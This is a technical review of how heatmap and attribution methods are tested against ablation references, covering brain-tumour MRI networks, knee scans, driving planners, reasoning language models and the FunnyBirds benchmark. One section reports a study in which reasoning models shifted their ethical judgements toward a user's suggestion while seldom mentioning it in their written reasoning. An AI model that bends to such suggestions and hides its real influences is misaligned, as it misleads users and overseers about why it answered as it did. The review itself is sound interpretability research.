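Jin and colleagues trained five networks to classify gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as lower-grade or high-grade. They divided the patients in a public dataset of 76 lower-grade and 293 high-grade cases into five groups, and tested each network on the group left out of its training. The average accuracy was 87.8%. They then measured each network's accuracy on every combination of MRI sequences, setting all the values in a missing sequence to zero, and calculated a Shapley value for each sequence.

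*One Map Does Not Fit All* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives the values for each network. The last column below can be calculated from the others, because the Shapley values add up to the accuracy with all four sequences minus the accuracy with none.

| Network | Accuracy | T1 | T1C | T2 | FLAIR | Accuracy on blank scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.55 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
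| 2 | 0.91 | −0.04 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.028 | 0.012 | −0.007 | −0.005 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.85 | −0.07 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.90 | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Four of the networks depend most on T1C, then FLAIR. Network 3 has a different order and values close to zero, which Jin and colleagues suggest may be due to poor training.

The last column suggests another cause. All blank scans are identical, so a network given only blank scans makes the same prediction for every patient. Network 3 must be predicting "high grade", which is correct for about 80% of patients and leaves less than 3 points for the sequences to add. The other four predict "lower grade", so they start at about 20% and have 63 to 70 points to gain. The networks may therefore differ much more in how they respond to blank scans than in how they use real ones. All five would have started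 at 50% if measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two grades.

Network 3's order is also mostly noise. Its values for T2 and FLAIR differ by 0.002, while classifying one patient differently in a test group of about 74 changes accuracy by 0.014.

Jin and colleagues also filled missing sequences with values sampled from healthy-looking regions instead of zeros. The ranking and size of the Shapley values stayed the same, which is reassuring because the choice of replacement can matter a great deal. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran deletion tests on a breast-MRI network, removing small patches instead of whole sequences. Replacing patches with an extremely dark value hid almost all of the difference between the best heatmap method, which scored 0.346, and a random order, which scored 0.355 (lower is better). When they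 instead blocked the patches inside the network's attention calculation, the best method scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512.

### How the heatmaps compared

Jin and colleagues ranked the sequences by setting each heatmap's negative values to zero and adding up the rest within each sequence. They measured the ranking's agreement with the reference using Kendall's tau-b. They also ran a deletion test on small regions, scored by how much faster accuracy fell than when regions were deleted in random order. The table gives both results, with the standard deviation of tau-b. The last column shows how much of the T1C heatmap fell inside the tumour in a separate test on artificial scans.

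| Method | Tau-b for sequences | Deletion test | Share inside tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGradient | 0.87 ± 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.81 ± 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.80 ± 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 ± 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Deconvolution | 0.73 ± 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 ± 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 ± 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
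| LIME | 0.53 ± 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| DeepLift | 0.53 ± 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.53 ± 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.47 ± 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.47 ± 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.27 ± 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

InputXGradient multiplies each input value by its gradient. Guided BackProp is a form of saliency that passes only positive signals back through the network. Guided GradCAM multiplies the Guided BackProp result by the Grad-CAM map.

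The other three methods, Grad-CAM, Kernel SHAP and Feature Permutation, have no tau-b because they gave all four sequences the same map. Grad-CAM cannot avoid this because the network merges the sequences in its first layer and Grad-CAM uses a later one. Kernel SHAP produced identical maps because the experiment used one set of image segments for all four sequences.

A fixed ranking that ignores the networks agrees with the five reference rankings better than 10 of the 13 methods do, although Jin and colleagues conclude that most methods correctly identified the important sequences. The ranking is based on comments from one neurosurgeon in the study, who said that many in the profession look only at FLAIR and T1C, and reported personally spending 90% of the time on T1C. It places T1C first, FLAIR second, and T1 and T2 tied for every network, and its mean tau-b with the reference rankings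 is 0.77.

High agreement in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that a method detected what a particular network uses. A harder test would include networks that clearly depend on different sequences. Only network 3 has an unusual order here, and that order is unreliable. Four sequences are also too few for a significant two-sided result on any single network.

### Why removing small regions gave poor agreement

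Feature Ablation came last, and Shapley value sampling tied for second last. These two methods might be expected to do best, because they remove parts of the input, as the reference does. Feature Ablation even uses the same replacement value, zero.

One likely reason is redundancy within a sequence. Feature Ablation removes one small image segment at a time. If a tumour covers five segments of the T1C scan and any one of them is enough for the network, every segment scores zero, and T1C gets a total of zero even though the network depends on it.

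Shapley value sampling can detect this kind of redundancy because it removes segments in many combinations. However, Jin and colleagues set negative scores to zero before adding up each sequence's scores, which can distort the totals. Suppose one T1C segment has a score of 0.5, and 100 T1 segments have no real effect but receive noisy scores, half of them +0.02 and half −0.02. The correct totals are 0.5 for T1C and 0 for T1, but without the negative scores, T1 has a total of 1 and ranks above T1C. Sampling more random orders would reduce the noise, but each heatmap already took more than half an hour to compute.

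Shapley value sampling's results also varied widely across the five networks. If there were no ties, its mean of 0.47 and spread of 0.65 are only possible with perfect agreement on three networks and −0.33 on the other two.

The methods ranked very differently on the deletion test. LIME, Shapley value sampling and Feature Ablation had the three highest scores, while InputXGradient, the best method for ranking sequences, was in the lower half. Across the 13 methods, the rank correlation between the two tests was −0.22, so a good result for whole sequences did not predict a good result for regions. The difference may partly arise because the deletion test removes small regions, which favours methods that work in the same way.

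### One reference for many patients

The reference gives one ranking for a whole test group, but each heatmap explains the prediction for one patient. The study's text describes large variation between patients, but the published figures are consistent with a single tau-b for each of the five networks. SmoothGrad's spread of 0.00 would be very unlikely across hundreds of patients but could easily occur across five networks. Jin and colleagues presumably combined the heatmaps from each test group before ranking the sequences, which would hide any differences between patients.

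Comparing each patient's heatmap with the group ranking would create a different problem, because it would penalize a method for correctly ranking the sequences in patients who differ from the group. Suppose a network relies most on T1C for 80 patients and most on FLAIR for the other 20, with T2 and T1 always third and fourth. A method that ranked the sequences correctly for every patient would have a tau-b of 0.67 for those 20 and an average of 0.93 overall, while a method that gave every patient the group ranking would average 1.

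A separate reference for each patient would solve this without any extra runs of the network. Measuring accuracy on all 16 combinations already requires running the network on every patient's scans 16 times. The experimenter would only have to save the output score from each run and calculate each patient's Shapley values from those scores.

### Artificial tumours

Jin and colleagues also made artificial scans in which they controlled which sequences indicated the tumour's grade. They used a generative model to create round tumours for lower-grade cases and irregular ones for high-grade cases. In T1C, the tumour's shape always matched the correct label. In FLAIR it matched 70% of the time, and T1 and T2 contained nothing that distinguished the grades. A new network trained on these scans reached 95.7% accuracy.

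Jin and colleagues tested the network on images in which T1C and FLAIR always contradicted each other. Accuracy was 99% when T1C was right and 0% when FLAIR was right. The network therefore followed T1C in nearly every case, although FLAIR was also informative by design, since 70% is well above chance.

The network had followed T1C almost every time, so they gave T1C an importance of 1 and the other sequences 0. FLAIR was informative in the data, but a network that can read T1C perfectly does not need it. The value of 0 goes slightly beyond the evidence, though, because a network that gave FLAIR a little weight, but never enough to override T1C, would produce the same two accuracies.

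Jin and colleagues next checked whether the heatmaps pointed to the tumour. Their score takes the share of each sequence's heatmap that lies inside the tumour and weights it by the sequence's importance. Only T1C counts here. Guided BackProp had the highest average score, 0.49, and scores varied widely between scans. InputXGradient, which had ranked the sequences best on real scans, averaged 0.23. Deconvolution averaged 0.04, although its tau-b on real scans had been 0.73.

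These scores come from a different network, so they do not show that the same heatmap was right about sequences and wrong about regions. That could still happen, because a sequence total does not depend on where in the scan the scores fall. If a method moved all of its T1C scores from the tumour to the skull, the T1C total would stay the same, but the heatmap would mislead a doctor about where the evidence lies.

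The scores on the artificial scans also have limits. The network may need the tissue just outside a tumour's edge to judge its shape, but highlighting that tissue lowers the score. Jin and colleagues also blurred the heatmaps slightly, which moves some of the heatmap values across the edge. A random heatmap's score would equal the tumour's share of the image. They do not report that share, so 0.49 may be far better than chance. Scores of 0.03 to 0.05 still mean that almost all of the T1C heatmap lay outside the tumour.

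Doctors' opinions would not have been a reliable substitute for these tests. Six neurosurgeons rated how well heatmaps of real scans matched their own judgement. They gave SmoothGrad the highest average rating, 0.7 out of 1, although it had almost the lowest score on the artificial tumours. InputXGradient received 0.1. The neurosurgeons also agreed little with one another, and they saw scans from only two patients.

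### The same test on knee scans

In a follow-up, *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (2023), Jin, Li and colleagues again tested 16 heatmap methods and concluded that all of them failed. For gliomas, they trained five networks on the same patients from different random starting points, and the gap between the methods shrank. Feature Ablation's mean tau-b rose from 0.27 to 0.60 and Shapley value sampling's from 0.47 to 0.59, while InputXGradient's fell from 0.87 to 0.64. The poor results for removing small regions had therefore depended partly on the particular networks and on how the first study split the patients.

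The follow-up also included networks that detect tears in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, from three MRI views. Agreement was much worse, with mean tau-b ranging from −0.52 for gradient saliency to 0.35 for LIME and Shapley value sampling. SmoothGrad, the best method on gliomas at 0.72, scored −0.43. Methods that did well on one task did not reliably do well on the other, and the tau-b between the two rankings of methods was 0.13.

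Three views can be ranked in only six ways, so the result for any one knee scan is very coarse. The knee networks also process each view separately before combining them, whereas the glioma networks merge the sequences at the start. That difference might explain some of the change. A heatmap method that passes this test on one network and task still needs to be tested again on others.

### Comparing networks with clinicians

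Kumar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Probing and Inducing Clinical Modality Grounding in Brain Tumor Segmentation*, removed sequences to test whether networks that outline tumours depend on the same sequences as radiologists. Radiologists use T1C to find the tumour core and the enhancing tumour (the part that contrast agent brightens), and FLAIR to find the whole tumour, including swelling. Kumar and Aggarwal set one sequence at a time to zero and measured the fall in the Dice score, a measure from 0 to 1 of the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines. The table shows the effect of removing the sequence that radiologists would use.

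| Network | Tumour core, without T1C | Enhancing tumour, without T1C | Whole tumour, without FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| VT-UNet | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

Kumar and Aggarwal then added four versions of Hyper-Connections to each network, which let it learn how to mix information between its layers instead of following a fixed rule. Dependence on FLAIR for the whole tumour increased in all 12 cases, by 0.01 to 0.15. Dependence on T1C increased in 8 of 12 cases for the tumour core and in 7 of 12 for enhancing tumour, where most of the changes were tiny.

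They describe the increases as more clinically aligned, but greater alignment did not always mean better performance. One version of VT-UNet had a dependence on T1C for the tumour core that was 0.10 higher than the original's, but its average Dice score on the test scans was the lowest of the 15 networks.

This experiment compares a network with clinicians, whereas a test of faithfulness compares an explanation with the network. The two can conflict. For example, removing FLAIR lowered SwinUNETR's whole-tumour score by only 0.10, so a heatmap that attributed most of the prediction to FLAIR would match a radiologist's expectations but might misrepresent the network.

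SwinUNETR may still use FLAIR despite the small drop, because T2 also shows fluid and may partly replace it. Removing one sequence at a time cannot reveal this. Chopra and Kurt (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition as a Multi-Contrast 3D MRI Selection Strategy*, tested all 16 combinations on another tumour-outlining network and replaced missing sequences with average brain values instead of zeros. FLAIR had the highest Shapley value, 0.336, followed by T1C at 0.258. The interaction between them was 0.307, about as large as either contribution, so removing one also loses much of what the network gains from having both. Results like these could serve as a reference for heatmaps, but neither Chopra and Kurt nor Kumar and Aggarwal tested any heatmaps.

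## Removing whole categories or single items in driving and language models

A single reference ranking for many brain scans can hide differences between patients. The problem is greater in driving, because a parked car may be irrelevant in one scene and block the road in the next. Researchers have tested driving models by removing whole categories and by removing one object at a time. Recent work on language models tests single tokens (words, word fragments and punctuation marks).

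### A steering model with thirteen channels

Khan, Schön and Wenzel (2019) ran an early experiment that removed whole categories, described in *Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a small network to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network's input was a map that assigned each pixel of the camera view to one of 13 categories, such as road or vehicle, with a separate channel for each category. After training, they set one channel at a time to zero and measured how much the steering error increased. The error increased most for sidewalks and road lines, followed by roads and fences.

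Khan and colleagues also made Grad-CAM heatmaps, which seemed to confirm the importance of road lines and sidewalks. This agreement cannot validate Grad-CAM, because the heatmaps came from a different network, which they had trained on ordinary colour images. That network could have steered by something missing from the label maps, such as the colour of the kerb. If it did, an accurate heatmap would have disagreed with the removal ranking, and one that wrongly highlighted the road lines would have agreed with it.

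They also judged the agreement by eye. In the sample images, the heatmaps highlighted fences, road lines, vehicles, the road, and the boundary between sidewalk and road. These include the top four categories in the removal ranking, but they did not total the heatmap values for each category, so there is no heatmap ranking to compare. A proper test would apply Grad-CAM to the 13-channel network and add up the heatmap values over the pixels of each category.

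The removal ranking has weaknesses too. Every pixel in the training data belonged to a category, but setting the road-line channel to zero creates pixels with no category, which the network had never seen. Khan and colleagues suggest relabelling the road lines as road instead.

Khan and colleagues merged pedestrians, vegetation, walls and buildings into "other", merged poles and traffic signs with fences, and retrained the system. The test error was 0.00911, compared with 0.00915 before. This error is an average over all the test images, so it would hardly change even if the car steered badly in the few where a pedestrian stepped into the road. The network also controlled only the steering, at a fixed throttle, so the test could not show whether a car needs to see pedestrians in order to brake.

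### What an average can hide

Suppose an experimenter takes a model that plans a car's speed and tests it on 1,000 scenes. For each category, the experimenter removes every instance of it from each scene and records how much the model's speed error changes in that scene.

| Category | Scenes containing it | Change in error in those scenes (m/s) | Average change, all scenes | Average absolute change, all scenes | Average absolute change where present |
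|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked cars | 400 | +2 in 200, −2 in 200 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Ambulances | 10 | +8 in each | 0.08 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Lamp posts | 1,000 | +0.1 in each | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Parked cars rank last by average change because they help the model in some scenes and mislead it in others, and these effects cancel out. Ambulances have by far the largest effect wherever they appear, but they rank below lamp posts because they appear in only 1% of scenes. Averaging absolute changes ranks parked cars first but ambulances last. Ambulances rank first only when each category's average is limited to the scenes that contain it.

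An attribution method could score every object correctly and still do badly in this comparison. If the experimenter averaged its scores over only the scenes where each category appears, ambulances would rank first, parked cars second and lamp posts third. Spearman's rho between that ranking and the ranking by average change would be −0.5.

*RHALE* (2023), which describes a method for plotting how a feature affects a model's output, calls this problem aggregation bias. The method reports the standard deviation of the individual effects alongside their average. For parked cars, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation 2 m/s, which shows that opposite effects cancel out. *Effector* (2024), a software package for similar plots, uses a measure of this variation to decide when to split the data into groups and describe each separately.

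Cancellation also happens with real driving data. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested models that predict a self-driving vehicle's path from the movements of surrounding road users. The error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of six predicted paths. Removing all stationary road users, such as parked cars, changed one model's average error only from 0.250 to 0.249 metres. But the average absolute change per scene was 0.043 metres, or 17% of the original error, because increases in some scenes nearly cancelled decreases in others when averaged.

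Absolute changes have their own drawbacks, because random variation doesn't cancel out and they tend to grow with the number of objects removed. Roelofs and colleagues asked people to mark the road users that would influence a human driver. Removing those changed the error by 0.145 metres on average across six models, and removing all the others changed it by 0.131 metres. But the second group was much larger. When they removed only as many unmarked road users as marked ones, the change fell to 0.051 metres.

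Averages for single objects can be misleading in another way. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, studied Alpamayo 1, a model that plans a car's path from camera images. In 210 street scenes, they used an image generator to replace one object at a time with a plausible background, then measured the average distance between the paths planned before and after. The table shows the five most common classes.

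| Class | Objects | Average shift (m) | Largest shift (m) | Scenes in which an object of this class had the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 3.931 | 9 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 3.548 | 30 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 4.534 | 41 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 5.276 | 48 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 7.782 | 78 |

The average shift and the number of scenes in the last column give exactly opposite rankings. A typical bus matters more than a typical car, but the most influential object in a scene is far more often a car because there are so many cars. A car caused the largest single shift, although a quarter of all cars caused shifts of 0.054 metres or less.

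The average for traffic lights also combines red and green lights, whose removal had different effects. Among the 119 lights whose colour Panda and colleagues could identify, removing a red one shifted the path by 0.758 metres on average and removing a green one by 0.229 metres. Treating red and green lights as separate categories would show this difference.

### Single objects and attention in PlanT 2.0

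The largest comparison of attribution scores with single-object removals in driving concerns PlanT 2.0, a transformer described in *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025). The model receives a list of nearby objects with their positions and types, along with a map and the route, rather than camera images. An object can therefore be removed by deleting it from the list, without filling in the background behind it.

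*PlanT* (2022), which introduced the original version, reported that the network could reliably identify the most relevant object in a scene. To test this, the researchers gave a separate, rule-based driver only the object that PlanT attended to most and checked how well the driver avoided collisions. This shows whether the object matters for safe driving, but not whether PlanT itself used it.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured the effect on the network directly. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and recorded the change in planned speed, Δv, and the average displacement of the planned path, ADE. An object's relevance is

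R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

and the object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. The two thresholds come from a test of noise. PlanT 2.0's output changes slightly when the same objects appear in a different order, and 99% of these changes were below the thresholds.

They combined the attention weights in three ways. *Last* averages only the final layer's weights across its attention heads, the parallel units that each calculate their own weights. *Sum* adds the weights from all heads and layers, as the original PlanT did. *Rollout* multiplies the layers' weights together to trace how information passes through the whole network.

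The selection rule ranks objects by attention score and counts those above the first large drop as relevant. A drop is large if the ratio of one score to the next reaches a set cut-off. With a cut-off of 1.1 and scores of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.10, the rule selects the first two objects, because the first score is only 1.05 times the second, but the second is 3.8 times the third. If no ratio reaches the cut-off, the rule selects no objects.

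Recall is the share of relevant objects that the rule selects, and precision is the share of selected objects that are relevant. *Last* did worst on both measures. *Rollout* had higher precision than *Sum* but lower recall. The table shows the results for *Sum* by road type, using the cut-off that maximised each measure (1.1 for recall and 2.0 for precision).

| Measure | Straight road, one lane | Straight road, several lanes | Intersection, one lane | Intersection, several lanes |
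|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | No such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object selected | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects selected | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez conclude that attention works in simple scenes but not complex ones, and that it reflects correlation rather than causal influence. They suggest the network learned to attend to the vehicle directly ahead because it was trained to imitate a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to that vehicle. In one intersection scene, attention selected a car ahead that was leaving the intersection and missed one crossing the planned path.

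The drop in recall from one relevant object to two is weaker evidence than it looks. With a cut-off of 1.1, the rule selects only one object whenever the highest score is more than 10% above the second, which limits recall to 50% in a scene with two relevant objects. The observed recall of 47.6% to 48.6% is what we would expect if the rule always selected one object and that object was relevant at least 95% of the time. The second relevant object may often have had the second-highest attention score. Checking whether the two relevant objects had the two highest attention scores would settle this.

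The low precision is a more serious problem. On single-lane straight roads, attention almost always found the relevant object when there was one, but only about a quarter of the objects it selected were relevant. Many of the errors probably come from scenes where no object passed the threshold, for example because the car ahead was moving at the same speed. Because attention weights are shares of a fixed total, they can show that one object receives more attention than the others, but not whether removing it would change the plan.

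Some apparent errors may also come from the thresholds, since an object that changes the planned speed by 1.9 m/s (almost 7 km/h) counts as irrelevant. Averaging the network's output over several orderings of the objects would reduce the noise and allow lower thresholds. The attention score also adds up the weights for two outputs that control speed and 20 that control steering, so an object that matters only for braking may get a low total.

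*DROID* (2021), an earlier study of real driving videos, found a similar difference between simple and complex traffic. Its network predicts whether a driver will stop. The researchers removed road users one at a time to find the one whose removal most increased the predicted chance of driving on. They checked this road user, and the one that received the most attention, against the cause of the stop that people had marked. Average accuracy in congestion was almost the same for removal (57.5%) and attention (57.4%), but for crossing vehicles it was 32.5% for removal and 25.0% for attention. These figures measure agreement with human labels of why the driver stopped, which may differ from what the network used.

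In the Oxford office experiment, attention agreed best with class ablation. PlanT 2.0's results are consistent with this, because attention can rank categories fairly well on average and still select irrelevant objects in individual scenes.

### When two cars block the same lane

Removing single objects avoids averaging over a category, but it doesn't avoid redundancy. Suppose two slow cars are driving one behind the other in the only available lane, and the model plans to follow them at 5 m/s.

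| Cars in the scene | Planned speed (m/s) | Change from the full scene | R, from speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | – | – |
| Nearer car removed | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Farther car removed | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both removed | 13 | 8 | 4 |

When there are two cars ahead, removing the nearer one lets the driving model close the gap, but the farther one soon limits its speed. If removing either car alone leaves the planned path unchanged, neither counts as relevant, although together they lower the planned speed by 8 m/s. An attention method that selected the nearer car would be given a false positive. The scene would also be excluded from recall, which covers only scenes with at least one relevant object. Queues of traffic could therefore explain part of the low precision on straight roads, but measuring how much would require removing cars together.

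The result changes if the cars are side by side. In one of Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's scenes, two slow vehicles blocked both lanes, and both counted as relevant because removing either one opened a lane.

Removing a whole category solves the problem of interchangeable objects when they all belong to that category. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed all the traffic cones behind the warning sign in a simulated roadworks scene. PlanT 2.0 then failed to steer around the sign, which showed that it had been reacting to the cones. Removing one cone might have changed nothing, because the others would have remained.

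But inputs from different categories can also be redundant. *DROID* gives the example of a driver who stops behind another car at a red light. Removing all the cars leaves the red light as a reason to stop, and removing all the traffic lights leaves the car, so neither category appears to matter.

### Testing single edits in reasoning models

In language models, single-item tests can show where in a text an influence takes effect. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that write out their reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models read accounts of ethical conflicts and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. In one version of each prompt, the user suggested that the writer was, which lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. Yet a search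 of 500 responses from each model found that only 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's mentioned the suggestion.

To find where the suggestion had its effect, Im and colleagues kept a written response fixed and compared the model's probabilities for each next token with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They then trained a small additional network to edit the model's internal activations at each token. These edits make a model given one version of the prompt behave more as if it had received the other, without changing the text.

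Integrated Gradients scored each edit by how much it helped close the gap between the two sets of probabilities. As a reference, Im and colleagues cancelled one edit, kept the others and measured how much the gap changed. They tested ten edits this way in each response, the five with the largest scores in either direction and five chosen at random.

| Ranking compared with the effect of cancelling an edit | Gemma, median rho | DeepSeek, median rho |
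|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP, another attribution method | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Integrated Gradients clearly did better than the size of the edits alone. But when Im and colleagues tested every token in ten responses from each model, the correlations were lower. They suspect that most tokens have scores close to zero, so noise affects their order more.

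This effect can be strong. Suppose five edits have large effects in the same direction and the rest have almost none. A method always ranks those five above the others but orders the edits within each group at random. Its expected rho is 0.76 on a sample of the five large edits and five others. On all the edits in a text of 1,000 tokens, the same method still ranks the five large edits first, but its expected rho is about 0.015 because the random order of the other 995 dominates the result.

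The calculation also shows that the medians of 0.58 and 0.68 are not strong evidence that Integrated Gradients orders the important edits correctly, since a method that only separates them from the rest could score higher. Five random picks from a long text would rarely include an important edit that the method had missed, so a better test would also select edits by the size of their measured effect.

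The edits reproduce only part of the suggestion's influence (47.8% of the gap for DeepSeek), so Im and colleagues also tested the original models, using categories of tokens instead of single tokens. The words of the question and filler tokens, such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation, often had high scores. The researchers replaced the activations at all of these tokens with those from the other version of the prompt. This closed 16.2% of the gap for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times as much as replacing the activations at the same number of random tokens.

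Testing the whole group can detect effects that several filler tokens share, which cancelling one edit at a time might miss. But it does not show which tokens matter. In Gemma's texts, fewer than a third (29.5%) of the four-space indents were among the top 5% of scores.

### Choosing between categories and single items

A category-level reference suits decisions about a whole category, such as whether a car's detection system needs to recognise traffic cones. It is also better when items of the same kind can replace one another.

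Combining many items also helps when single effects are too noisy to rank. Alpamayo 1 produces somewhat different paths each time it runs, and Panda and colleagues repeated their analysis with three random seeds. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank, and 39.7% of those in a scene's top three stayed there. An attribution method's ranking could not closely match a reference ranking that changes this much. More runs per removal would make the object rankings more reliable, and repeated runs on unaltered images would show how large a shift can arise by chance.

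An item-level reference suits explanations of a single decision, such as why a car braked at a particular moment. It is also needed when a category's effects differ in direction, or when the category rarely appears but is sometimes decisive. In these cases, the experimenter should compare attribution scores with removal effects within each scene, then average the agreement across scenes. Averaging the effects first would let opposite effects cancel, as they did with the parked cars.

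## Controlled tests with parts that can be removed cleanly

Deleting a traffic cone from PlanT 2.0's object list leaves no trace, but erasing one from a photograph leaves a gap, and whatever fills the gap can also affect the model. Some researchers deal with this by rendering images with a part left out, or by training the model on images that have gaps. Others plant a feature that the model has to use, rather than removing anything.

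### What a gap does to a model

A gap can lower a model's score just by looking strange, as the masked flatworm photograph showed. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) roughly measured this effect in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They used photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, divided each photograph into 16 patches, and blanked the patch whose removal did the most damage. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 41.9%. After further training on photographs with one patch missing, it fell only from 76.9% to 54.0%, so the loss shrank from 34 points to 23. Unfamiliarity probably explains much of the difference, but the extra training may also have taught the network to make better use of the other 15 patches.

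People cannot judge by eye whether a gap will be unfamiliar to a model, because this varies between models. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two ResNet-50 networks trained differently. When they filled large areas with the dataset's average colour, one network soon lost confidence in the original class. The other kept predicting it, because its training had included heavily altered images. Filling the gaps with pieces of other photographs badly disrupted the first network's predictions because the new content contradicted the old, even though each piece was natural.

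The outline of a gap can also reveal what was removed. If an experimenter paints every chair grey, the model may still recognise the chairs by their shape, which makes them look less important than they are. Blücher and colleagues found that, with simple fillings, gaps that followed the outlines of objects left a network more confident in the original class than square gaps did.

Hesse and colleagues avoid this leak by choosing square patches at random. If the choice of mask M does not depend on the class C, then

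I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C) = 0

where H measures uncertainty and I is the information that the mask carries about the class. They note that masks based on the image's content could leak information. Class ablation has to choose its masks by content, so this guarantee does not cover it. Covering each chair with a rectangle would hide the outline but still reveal the chair's size and position.

### How the replacement value changes the ranking

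The replacement value affects the result even if the altered input resembles the model's training data. Suppose a model's score is 2s + 3r, where s and r are the brightness of the sky and the road on a scale from 0 to 1. In one photograph, s is 0.9 and r is 0.5. Replacing a region lowers the score by the region's weight times the fall in brightness.

| Replacement | Drop for sky | Drop for road | Ranked first |
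|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0 for both) | 1.8 | 1.5 | Sky |
| Mid-grey (0.5 for both) | 0.8 | 0 | Sky |
| Average photograph (sky 0.8, road 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.9 | Road |

All three rows are correct, because each compares the photograph with a different alternative. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would score the sky 1.8 and the road 1.5. These scores would match the first row exactly but put the regions in the wrong order for the third. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of mismatch between an explanation's baseline and the values used to test it in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*.

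In deletion tests, the ranking of attribution methods can depend heavily on the set-up. Blücher and colleagues tested 100 photographs with 40 set-ups, which combined five fillings, four patch sizes and two networks. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most important patches were deleted first, and 23 when the least important were deleted first. In an example with three methods and four set-ups, Integrated Gradients came first twice and last twice. Anyone promoting a method could look for a set-up that favours it. Taking the difference between the results for the two deletion orders reduced the number of rankings to seven, but class ablation cannot use this correction because it has no deletion order to reverse.

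Researchers disagree about whether filling the gaps with image generators solves the problem. Blücher and colleagues favour a diffusion model because the networks then stayed most confident in the original class and behaved much like a transformer that skips the missing patches. Cai and colleagues object that with generators, experimenters can't precisely control what they remove. The networks may also stay confident only because the generator has restored the missing object.

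### FunnyBirds

In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse and colleagues avoided gaps by rendering their own images. The dataset contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, each with a unique combination of beak, wing, foot, eye and tail designs. To remove the beak, the experimenter renders the scene again without it, so whatever was behind the beak becomes visible.

A bird without a beak would still be unfamiliar to a model trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five random parts from half of the training images. If several species matched the remaining parts, all of them counted as correct during training. With every part removed, models could classify the images no better than by guessing, so the backgrounds did not reveal the species.

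The reference score for a part is the fall in the model's score for the correct species when that part is missing. Hesse and colleagues calculate the part's attribution score by adding up the attributions of all pixels in the part and along its edges. For each image, they calculate Spearman's rho between the five reference scores and the five attribution scores, then average it over the test set. This is class ablation applied to one image at a time, so effects in different images cannot cancel out.

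They tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method. They published rho rescaled to ½ + rho/2, so a score of 0.5 means no correlation. The table converts the scores back to rho for the methods they tested on three common image networks.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
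| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Input × gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

RISE repeatedly covers random areas of an image and gives high scores to areas that tend to be visible when the model's score is high. LIME's published score on the same three networks is 0, but only because its maps mark pixels as important or not and cannot rank the parts. The other six combinations ranged from −0.52 for ProtoPNet, which explains a prediction by pointing to similar training images, to 0.52 for BagNet and for an attention method on ViT-B/16.

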